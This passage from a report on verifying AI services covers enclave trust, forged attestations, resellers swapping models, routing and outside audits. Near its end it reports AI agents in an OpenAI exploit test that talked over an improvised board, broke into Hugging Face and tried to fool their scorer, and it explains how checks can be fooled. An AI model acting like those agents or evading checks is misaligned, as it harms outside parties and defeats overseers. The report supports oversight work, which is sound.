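|---|---|---|
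| Messages to and from the model | The model provider or an independent relay | Messages that the framework hid, changed or invented |
| Actions and their results | The service that carried them out | Unlogged actions and false tool results |
| Approvals, with the exact recipient and content | A separate authorisation server | Approvals that nobody gave, or gave for something else |
| The guardrail's code and its verdicts | A program in an attested enclave | Skipped or altered checks |
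| The latest hash of the framework's own log | Any outside party | Later edits and deletions |

The framework's owner can keep the rest, such as the agent's working notes, which help explain why it acted but are poor evidence of what it did.

The record keepers also need to be independent of each other. In Zhao's example, the firm's own departments supply all the records, which is enough to catch a faulty agent or a dishonest employee who controls only one of the logs. A regulator who distrusts the whole firm would need at least one outside record, such as the model provider's copies or the log of the mail server that received the email.

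## Who must still be trusted when an enclave is used

Enclaves can support identity, execution and evaluation claims even if the overseer doesn't trust the machine's operator. But they rely on the chip's attestation, so the overseer must still trust the chip's manufacturer and firmware, the people who wrote the measured software, whoever guards the building, and usually a cloud company.

### The chip maker and its firmware

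Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who holds the secret key built into a chip, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign an attestation for any software, even without the chip. The signature would be genuine, so checking it would not expose the fraud. An overseer would need evidence that doesn't depend on the key, such as a clearly different reply when the same request is run again on another machine.

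The manufacturer may also check the attestation. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that compares a GPU's attestation with known good values. A customer who relies on this service trusts Nvidia for the key, the firmware and the result of the check.

Firmware takes the measurements, so corrupt firmware could report the approved hash while loading a different program. Most of Nvidia's firmware is closed-source. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the system works from scattered documents and experiments on its only open-source component, and speculates about the parts the researchers could not test. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later conference talk, calls the system a major step forward but concludes that its proprietary components still make security analysis difficult.

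Outsiders sometimes find faults at this level. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD's chips used an insecure hash when checking the signature on their microcode. An attacker could have exploited this flaw to load malicious microcode beneath an enclave. Thompson had warned about this layer in 1984.

### The cloud company

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares what customers can check at the three largest cloud providers.

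On Google's standard confidential machines, an attestation shows that the machine has a genuine Intel chip and that its start-up firmware matches a file Google publishes. It doesn't show that the machine is in a Google building, because the developer could run the same file elsewhere and get an attestation that looks identical. Google also hasn't published the firmware's source code, so a customer can confirm which file is running but can't easily find out what it does.

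Microsoft's Azure adds a signature showing that the machine belongs to Azure. However, the chip measures a layer of Microsoft's software that sits beneath the customer's system, and outsiders can't match the running copy to its published source. Amazon's Nitro enclaves do not encrypt memory, and Amazon signs the attestations itself. Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail ran on Amazon's cloud, so their guarantees presumably depend on Amazon's honesty.

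Running the same work at several companies would help expose a dishonest one, since a single honest host is enough to reveal that the results differ. But every host that holds the weights is another place they could leak from. An overseer who wants reliable results would therefore prefer more hosts than a developer who wants to protect its model.

### The authors of the measured software

An attestation is still valid if the software it covers is malicious. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists problems that the company's enclaves don't prevent, including a malicious system image from the model's provider, insecure code for running the model, and an application that logs users' data. Reading the source code can expose these problems if a reproducible build links the source to the measured file.

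The enclave's measurement may not cover some settings. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized this problem. A developer could publish genuine code for a safety filter, then turn the filter off with a start-up option that the enclave doesn't measure. To catch this, an auditor has to compare the measured items with everything that can change how the program behaves.

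Hashing the weights badly can cause a similar problem. If the hash covers the numbers but not their arrangement, two models that behave very differently could have the same hash, even if nobody has broken the hash function.

### Whoever guards the building

In 2025, academic teams with physical access to current server chips used equipment that cost under $1,000 to extract attestation keys, then forged attestations that passed Intel's standard check. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that this also undermines Nvidia's GPU attestation, so an operator could run an AI model without enclave protection while claiming to use it.

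The forged statements look genuine, so an overseer would have to rely on access records, cameras or a staff member who reports what happened. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the latest of these attacks outside research. The Ritual developer writes that updates can't repair the underlying weakness, which will last as long as the affected chips do.

The manufacturers mostly responded by restating what their products are for. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice named after one of the attacks, Intel keeps physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD said it planned no fix for the same reason. But in December 2025, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released firmware fixes for a different attack that also requires physical access, while still classing that attack as outside its threat model.

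Nvidia may now claim less protection against physical attacks than it once did. In August 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) listed "basic physical attacks" among the threats that the company's enclaves address and excluded only "sophisticated" ones. By June 2026, Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* listed physical attack, without qualification, among the threats its enclaves do not protect against. The newer document covers one type of deployment, so the difference may be simpler wording and not a change of policy.

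The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), judged that enclaves make attacks harder and add a significant layer of defence, but are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer secures it, and a customer controls the data. The design protects the customer from the cloud company, but manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. An ordinary customer can tolerate this gap because a large cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its own servers.

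In AI oversight, the suspected party may be the developer, which may also have written the measured software, bought the servers and hired the guards. It can then work on the machines in private for as long as it likes. Nvidia offers a version of its enclaves that protects AI companies operating dedicated servers from the owner of the infrastructure. This version treats the AI company's own host software and administrators as trusted, although they are what an outside overseer has most reason to worry about.

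Some AI companies try to protect users from their own staff. Cohere's *Security Model* includes privileged Cohere insiders among the adversaries its enclave service should resist, but lists deep physical access as a remaining risk.

A regulator could also host the developer's model itself. Nvidia has published a design in which a developer sends its encrypted model to run on a customer's own machines. With this design, the regulator would have much less reason to fear forged attestations, because it would control the building that houses the chips. The developer would then have to trust the regulator not to attack the chips and steal the weights.

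Even a genuine attestation covers only the enclave that produced it. As Gloria Z notes, the same machine could run a second enclave with a different model, and neither would detect the other. Attestation therefore can't support a completeness claim unless something else accounts for the rest of the machine.

### Moving the machine to a third party

An overseer could require the developer to use a host that has no reason to help it cheat. An attacker at a large cloud company would have to get equipment past guards, identity checks and cameras, and several people would probably find out. The Ritual developer considers trusting such a data centre the most practical option today.

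The developer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's enclaves before moving to Apple. Glaze argues that ordering staff to steal from customers would make no business sense, because one whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business. This argument is weaker in AI oversight, because the developer is the cloud company's customer and would benefit if the company helped it deceive a regulator.

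The host may also be the developer, as Google was in the Gemini pilot. A government with authority over both the cloud company and the chip maker could force them to cooperate, although the Ritual developer calls the chip maker's part speculative. A third-party host is most convincing if it has no financial tie to the developer and the overseer is not worried about the government where the host operates.

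### Proving where the machine stands

A forged attestation could come from a chip in someone's basement, so several projects try to show who has custody of a particular chip. Intel has published the Platform Ownership Endorsement standard, in which a hosting company signs the identifier that appears in a chip's attestations. If somebody resets the chip, the identifier changes and the old endorsement no longer applies. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel had not yet released the tools for using this standard, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

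Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls a given chip. The provider doesn't have to sign anything, but the witnesses have to check every processor separately, which would be slow for a large data centre.

Such checks are already in demand. Every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or introduced restrictions afterwards, so none would admit a machine on the basis of a valid attestation alone.

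Proof of custody would expose someone using a key stolen from an unregistered chip, but not an insider who attacked a registered one. If a developer runs its own data centre, the endorsement would correctly show that the developer controls the chips, and outsiders would still have to trust the developer.

### Seals and inspection

If a developer keeps its own machines, an overseer could put them in enclosures that show when somebody has opened them. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for AI governance should aim to reveal tampering and need not make it impossible, and compares this with the work of international nuclear inspectors.

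A seal helps only if somebody inspects it. If inspectors come once a month and find a broken seal, up to a month of attestations from that machine is in doubt. The seal also has to go on before the developer can extract the key, and the overseer must reject attestations from any chip not on its list of sealed machines.

More ambitious designs put a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much these designs reduce performance. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering, one use of such hardware, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

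Inspection could also reduce the need to trust the chip maker. Gloria Z favours open chip designs, which rival parties could examine, and points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use open designs. But a published design doesn't show that the chip in a server matches it. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on ways to inspect finished chips without destroying them. It also has a four-year programme on signing keys derived from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy.

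If inspectors can examine only a sample of the chips, the sampling formula applies here too. Examining 300 of 10,000 chips would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip if 100 were bad, but only a 3% chance if just one were. Gloria Z adds that giving an auditor access to the factory only means that people must trust the auditor instead. That may still be an improvement, because each side in a dispute could send its own auditor.

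An overseer who has the weights and a trustworthy record of the developer's inputs and outputs can re-run a sample of replies instead of relying on the developer's chips.

### Enclaves that span many GPUs

A GPU enclave can now span several GPUs, though older accounts often describe it as limited to one, which would rule out most large models. With Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, one enclave could use eight GPUs, but the data passing between them was unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts this data too.

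Verma and Drean ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 in a single enclave with eight Blackwell GPUs (*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, 2026). Asad and Grunseid did the same with a model of 397 billion weights (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Gloria Z's statement in June 2026 that frontier models are too large for a single enclave is therefore too sweeping. Developers don't publish the sizes of the leading closed models, so outsiders can't tell which of those would fit.

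The overhead depends heavily on the software. Yin and Wang (2026) measured larger losses than Nvidia did, and Verma and Drean found a very wide range:

| Source | Work on Blackwell GPUs | Cost of using an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving a model of 229 billion weights on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Nvidia | Serving a model of 397 billion weights | 1% to 7.5% lower throughput |
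| Yin and Wang | Serving language models | 13% to 27% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Serving, with different programs and loads | about 1% to over 100% more time per token |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Verma and Drean | Training Llama 3.3 70B on eight GPUs | 21% to 30% lower throughput |

Inside an enclave, a GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the processor has to send each instruction to the GPU over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this added about 12 millionths of a second per instruction. When their test program sent about 181 instructions separately for each step of writing, it took 2.4 times as long in the enclave. Recording the instructions once and replaying them with a single command reduced the slowdown to 4%. Training is harder to speed up this way because the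 GPUs constantly exchange large amounts of encrypted data.

These researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in enclaves, but the slower results suggest that not all of them were trying to make enclaves look good. A well-configured enclave adds far less overhead than proving replies with FlashProve, but the overseer has to trust the chip maker and everyone else involved in the enclave. Asad and Grunseid tested only speed and assumed the enclaves were secure.

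Nvidia has since extended enclaves to a full rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat, and Nvidia lists the system as in full production. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the system runs almost as fast with encryption as without it, but the eight-GPU measurements can't confirm this. An Nvidia talk in the programme of CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as one system. An overseer would have to trust the firmware in all of them.

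## Measurements of commercial model services

Few commercial services give customers a proof or attestation that identifies the model, so most of what outsiders know about these services comes from sending them questions. Several groups have done this with resellers, companies that host open-weight models, and developers' own services. Their measurements mostly provide evidence about whether a service runs the model it names. Services that claim to offer the same model can behave very differently, but the measurements rarely show why.

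### Unofficial resellers

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access in every country, and their prices can be too high for a student or a small laboratory. Resellers fill this gap by selling access to proprietary models through their own accounts, without documenting where the replies come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs".

The researchers started with the code published with papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 used at least one such reseller. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses and found 17 resellers and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since shut down.

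The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the advertised one. In a trial on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of those that served the advertised model. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one in a set of 24 such endpoints on average.

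The 11 mismatches vary a lot:

| Advertised model | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An earlier DeepSeek model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before answering |
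| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model |

A reseller can save money by answering GPT-5 requests with a small open-weight model, but four of the 11 matches point to a larger or newer model than the one requested. These don't look like simple cheating, since a reseller presumably loses money by answering GPT-5-mini requests with GPT-5. The tool may have confused closely related models, or the resellers may have used whichever account had credit left.

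Even the GLM-4-9B matches are hard to reconcile with the resellers' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Resellers A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below OpenAI's own GPT-5 service, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse. The similarly small Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% when the researchers ran it alone. The resellers may have sent only some requests to the small model. Alternatively, LLMmap may have picked the nearest entry in its database even though no entry closely resembled the replies. The resellers' replies were 21 to 24 units from GLM-4-9B's fingerprint, whereas replies from the real GPT-5 were 13 units from GPT-5's.

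Zhang, Jiang and colleagues write that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model ran. They call a mismatch a "deceptive model claim", but say the term describes the gap between the advertisement and the evidence, not the seller's intent. They do not extend the result to the 14 resellers they did not test.

The largest loss of quality came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint test. On MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, Google's own service for Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly, while all three resellers scored about 37%. The drops were nearly identical, between 46.5 and 47.2 points, so they may share a cause, such as a common supplier or default setting. The researchers suggest that the resellers ran the right model with its reasoning turned off or sharply limited, but they did not test this. If so, the resellers' identity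 claim could be true even though a doctor would get more wrong answers from them than from Google.

Research that relies on resellers of model access can also be wrong. In one test, researchers used a jailbreak called FlipAttack to get harmful answers from Gemini-2.5-flash and scored how harmful the answers were. Answers from Google's own service scored 0.90, while those from resellers scored about 0.67. A safety researcher using one of these resellers would have reported that the model was safer than it is.

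Price had no clear relationship with lost accuracy across the 24 endpoints, though with so few endpoints only a strong relationship would have shown up. Some resellers elsewhere in the market now display badges reading "model verification passed", which their customers cannot check.

### Gateways that offer many models

A gateway lets a programmer use models from several developers through one account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways. They sent 55 questions to the developers' official services, trained classifiers on the answers, then sent the same questions to each gateway five times.

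The classifier identified 97% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5 service as GPT-5. Across the gateways that offered GPT-5, the rate ranged from 13% to 97%. Since one gateway matched the official service, using an intermediary does not by itself lower the rate. A low rate could still result from a hidden system prompt or an altered setting rather than a different model.

The researchers also held 25-turn conversations in which they stated a preference early, changed it halfway, and asked about it at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the new preference in all five runs. At one gateway, the model labeled GPT-4o passed the turn-24 check in only one of five runs and the turn-25 check in two. That gateway may have used a weaker model or dropped the early messages to save money.

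The bills were mostly accurate. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what their published prices and reported usage implied. One charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8%. One of the eight consistent bills still looked odd, because the gateway reported 82% more output than OpenAI's service had produced on the same test.

Lin and colleagues did not establish the cause of any of these differences. They also did not name the gateways, so customers cannot use the results to choose a gateway.

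### Companies that host open-weight models

Anyone can host an open-weight model if its licence allows, so these companies don't need to hide where their model came from. Their services still differ. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared 19 endpoints offering gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave each endpoint a fidelity score:

F = 100 × (1 − D/Z)

Here D measures how far the endpoint's token probabilities are from a reference endpoint's, and Z is a constant set using separate data. Thirteen endpoints running at 16-bit precision averaged 99.7. Six that used 8-bit precision or had names such as "Turbo" averaged 92.1, and they scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on AIME 2025.

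Gao, Wang and Yu present this as a way to detect secret compression, but the hosts had labelled those six endpoints themselves. The result therefore supports the claim that compression affects quality more than the claim that hosts hide it. Yuan and colleagues found that AIME scores are noisy, so the average over the six endpoints is more convincing than the gap between the best and worst. Gao, Wang and Yu give that gap as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another.

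Hosts can also differ in ways unrelated to the weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same model charged similar prices but varied more in speed, in how they reported errors, and in how much text they accepted. A host with a low text limit can't process a long contract even if it runs the right weights. The researchers work for the company that collected the data, and they did not test the quality of the replies.

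A service can also change after a customer has tested it. Chauvin and colleagues tracked token probabilities hourly on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. That works out at 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a regulator should expect roughly one change to a typical endpoint in the year after testing it. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation.

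The method can't distinguish new weights from new software. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which was probably a superficial edit. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers what had happened. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

One study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. This fits the suspicion that not every one of the many identification codes on OpenAI's replies marks a new set of weights, although the two studies covered different months.

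### Moonshot's tests for hosts of Kimi

Moonshot AI publishes tests that anyone can run on a service that hosts its Kimi models. The first tests covered tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, they send the service a fixed set of conversations and compare its tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

If Moonshot's service calls a tool in a conversations, the host does so in b, and both do so in t of the same ones, the usual measure of agreement (called F1) is

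2t / (a + b)

In November 2025, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's service made tool calls in 1,958 conversations and the host Fireworks did so in 1,703. Even if all 1,703 were among Moonshot's 1,958, the agreement would be only 93%. Perfect agreement is not a realistic standard, however, because the model chooses its words partly at random. For a faster version of its own service, Moonshot reports only that the agreement is at least 73%.

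Moonshot expanded the tests when it released Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six of them:

- a check that the host enforces the required settings, which it must pass before going on to the others
- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a broader test of questions about images
- AIME 2025, whose long answers expose compression and memory faults that short tests miss
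- the comparison of tool calls
- a programming test, which Moonshot has not released because it depends on other software

Running them all takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release, and it plans to publish a table of results.

Moonshot called the differences between hosts "widespread", but most of the causes it describes are mistakes. Many of the odd scores for an earlier model, K2 Thinking, came from people using the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot began enforcing the right ones on its own service. Some of the mistakes were Moonshot's own. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which explains why Kimi K2's tool calls failed on that popular serving program, tells users to download newer copies of the model with corrected chat templates. Even a host that had carefully installed the original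 files would have done badly on the test.

The tests are good at finding mistakes but poor at detecting deliberate cheating. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of how to check hosted models, notes that a host could use the right model for the public test questions and a cheaper one for everything else. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it ranks. The comparison of tool calls uses Moonshot's own service as the reference, so it can't reveal a fault in that service.

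### Faults in developers' own services

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, one put odd characters or broken code into replies, and one made the system choose worse responses too often.

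The first bug in Anthropic's postmortem sent some requests to servers configured for a different length of text. Anthropic reports that it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, while the bug was active had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too.

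The same model was also available through Amazon and Google, where the bug was much rarer. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor who sampled 20 requests at random from Anthropic's service in the worst hour would have had a 97% chance of finding an affected one. The auditor would have needed about 1,700 requests on Amazon's service when the bug peaked there, and at least 750,000 on Google's, for a 95% chance. A clean audit on one platform would therefore have given little reassurance to customers on another.

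Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it never reduces quality because of high demand. Outsiders can't confirm this directly, but the stray characters and uneven effects look much more like bugs than a plan to save money. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed inside the company for too long. While they lasted, Anthropic was a mistaken developer, selling a worse product than it believed.

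Something similar happened to Claude Code in spring 2026, again through three separate causes. Anthropic listed a lower default for how much the model reasons, a fault that it fixed on April 10, and an instruction in the system prompt to be less wordy. The company added that instruction on April 16 and withdrew it four days later because it had made the model worse at programming. A test of the weights would not have detected the problem, because the changes were in the software around the model.

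Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the program from the public, and that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. If a model gets about half the questions right, detecting a drop of three percentage points between two independent runs takes roughly 2,200 questions per run, the number needed for the gap to exceed two standard deviations.

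Insiders can also interfere. Chauvin and colleagues note that the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third. In each case, a proof that covered only Grok's weights would have passed.

### What a model name means under routing

Developers sometimes openly send requests to another model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it passed flagged cybersecurity questions from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8.

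This differs from a reseller that secretly replaces a random tenth of its replies, because here the substitution depends on the question. Let c(x) be the chance that the classifiers flag question x. The chance that a user gets reply y is then

Q(y | x) = (1 − c(x)) F(y | x) + c(x) O(y | x)

where F and O are the chances that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would give that reply. Suppose the classifiers flag 1% of all questions but 90% of those about breaking into computers. An auditor who samples everyday questions will find that the name is right 99% of the time. An auditor who asks about hacking will be talking to Opus 4.8 nine times out of ten.

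Safety testers tend to ask the questions that trigger the switch. Their results can be a fair guide to the danger that the public service poses, since the public gets the same treatment. But they are a poor guide to what the weights can do, because a vetted partner who put the same questions to the same weights through Claude Mythos 5 might get far more capable answers.

Under routing, a model name refers to a product made up of a set of models and a rule for choosing between them. Using that name can be honest if the developer publishes the rule, but an identity claim has to be about a particular reply. Some services return a model name with each reply, which helps when the provider is honest. *Ventor-QTest* advises auditors to keep these names as evidence but not to assume they are correct, because the provider writes them.

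### Services that publish attestations

Several companies now run models in secure enclaves and let users check the attestation. Their main promise is that nobody, including the company, can read the user's data.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper rather than a product description, explains why this promise gives little information about the model. It treats keeping the user's data secret and keeping the model's weights secret as separate goals, and says a service can pursue either one alone. To protect the weights, the model's owner must be able to confirm which program is handling them. An equivalent check for the user is optional. Without it, the paper says, the user's data may still be private, but the user has to trust the model's owner.

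Even with the optional check, the user confirms only that a genuine inference program is running and that it does not save or copy the data. A program that meets both conditions could still load a cheaper model. To verify which model is running, the attestation would have to include a hash of the weights, as in Attestable Audits.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the software its servers run and records each version in a public log. A user's device will not send data to a server whose attestation does not match the log. Researchers can run the server software on their own computers, and Apple has released some of the source code. This strongly supports an execution claim about how the servers treat data. However, none of the service's five stated requirements covers which model answers, and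 users have to trust Apple's chips as well as its software.

Google announced Private AI Compute, which uses its own AI chips, in November 2025. It hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service. The reviewers found a timing weakness that might help identify a user under certain conditions, and some flaws that could interrupt the service. They concluded that the design limits the exposure of users' data well, unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. That exception matters little to a user worried about hackers or a rogue employee, but an overseer has to consider it because the developer itself might be deceptive.

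WhatsApp's Private Processing, from Meta, lets people use AI on their messages, for example to summarise unread ones, without Meta reading them. The app checks the enclave's measurements against a record held by a third party, which makes it harder for Meta to give one user a special version of the software. The Trail of Bits audit mentioned earlier emphasised the danger of settings that the enclave doesn't measure. The check compares software, so a match does not show how good the model is or whether it is the one Meta tested.

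On September 16, 2026, Cohere added enclaves to Model Vault, a service that gives each business its own copy of Cohere's models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that every reply comes with an attestation covering the hardware, the software and the security policies. Cohere's list does not mention the model weights. When a machine starts, Intel's attestation service compares it with approved values, and customers can check the result with open-source tools. Kerner could not establish whether the full check happens for every request or only at start-up.

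An attestation is hard to interpret if outsiders can't read the software it identifies. Cohere plans to publish all of Model Vault's serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data, but had not done so at launch.

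## Case reports of outside audits and investigations

Measurements of a public service reveal little about what happens inside the company that built the model. To learn how a model was tested or what went wrong in an internal experiment, outsiders have to read the developer's records and talk to its staff. The published cases mostly support evaluation claims, and one includes a partial check of a completeness claim. In each case, readers have to trust the outside investigators, who had to trust the developer on some points.

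### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and his colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a useful measure of how much an audit relies on trust. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Tamper-evident logs across the company; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams |
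| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months | Years | Continuous |
| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
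| Still assumes | The company's statements are true | The areas examined are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography |

After three weeks of queries, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and that the company had followed its release rules. It would also check that the model it examined is the one the public uses, which an AAL-1 auditor normally takes on trust.

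In January, Brundage and his colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought either might become possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. An overseer who suspects the developer of lying therefore needs a kind of audit that did not yet exist in January.

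### The Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta released an open-weight model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But the model in second place was an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement mentioned this, though not prominently. The site's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer, and they published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. When they ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

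The organisers could see the replies and the votes, but they relied on Meta to submit the model it was about to release, or to say plainly that it had not. The votes were genuine, so the score was a fair result for the experimental version, but many readers assumed that it applied to the released weights. Outsiders could test that assumption because the weights were public.

Meta denied training its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

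*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site's rules allowed this. To see how much luck could add to the best score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, and their scores differed by 17 points. That suggests a random error of very roughly 12 points in each score. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would typically score about 24 points above its true level.

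The site's organisers disputed parts of the study and pointed out that any developer could test models before release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta in the ranking. An AAL-2 auditor with samples of Meta's test logs should have been able to find the other versions, but the ranking's readers had no access to those logs.

### Reviews of a developer's risk tests

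METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AAL-1. METR could query the model and read its raw *chain of thought*, the working text a model writes before its answer. OpenAI also answered a written questionnaire about its main safety claims, but querying a model can't show whether a company has described its internal practices correctly.

An outsider can also review the developer's own risk assessment. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained copies of it to be dangerous, to find out what a malicious user could do with the weights. METR (2025) reviewed the method and results and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI decided what kinds of recommendation were in scope. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post about the review to OpenAI for approval.

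OpenAI ran the experiments itself, so a good method would not prove that OpenAI had followed it. Since the weights are public, another laboratory could run a similar experiment and see whether it gets a more dangerous model.

A review is more informative when the reviewer publishes disagreements. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of Anthropic's reasoning, so readers could see which arguments METR accepted.

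### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, were communicating on an improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

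Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

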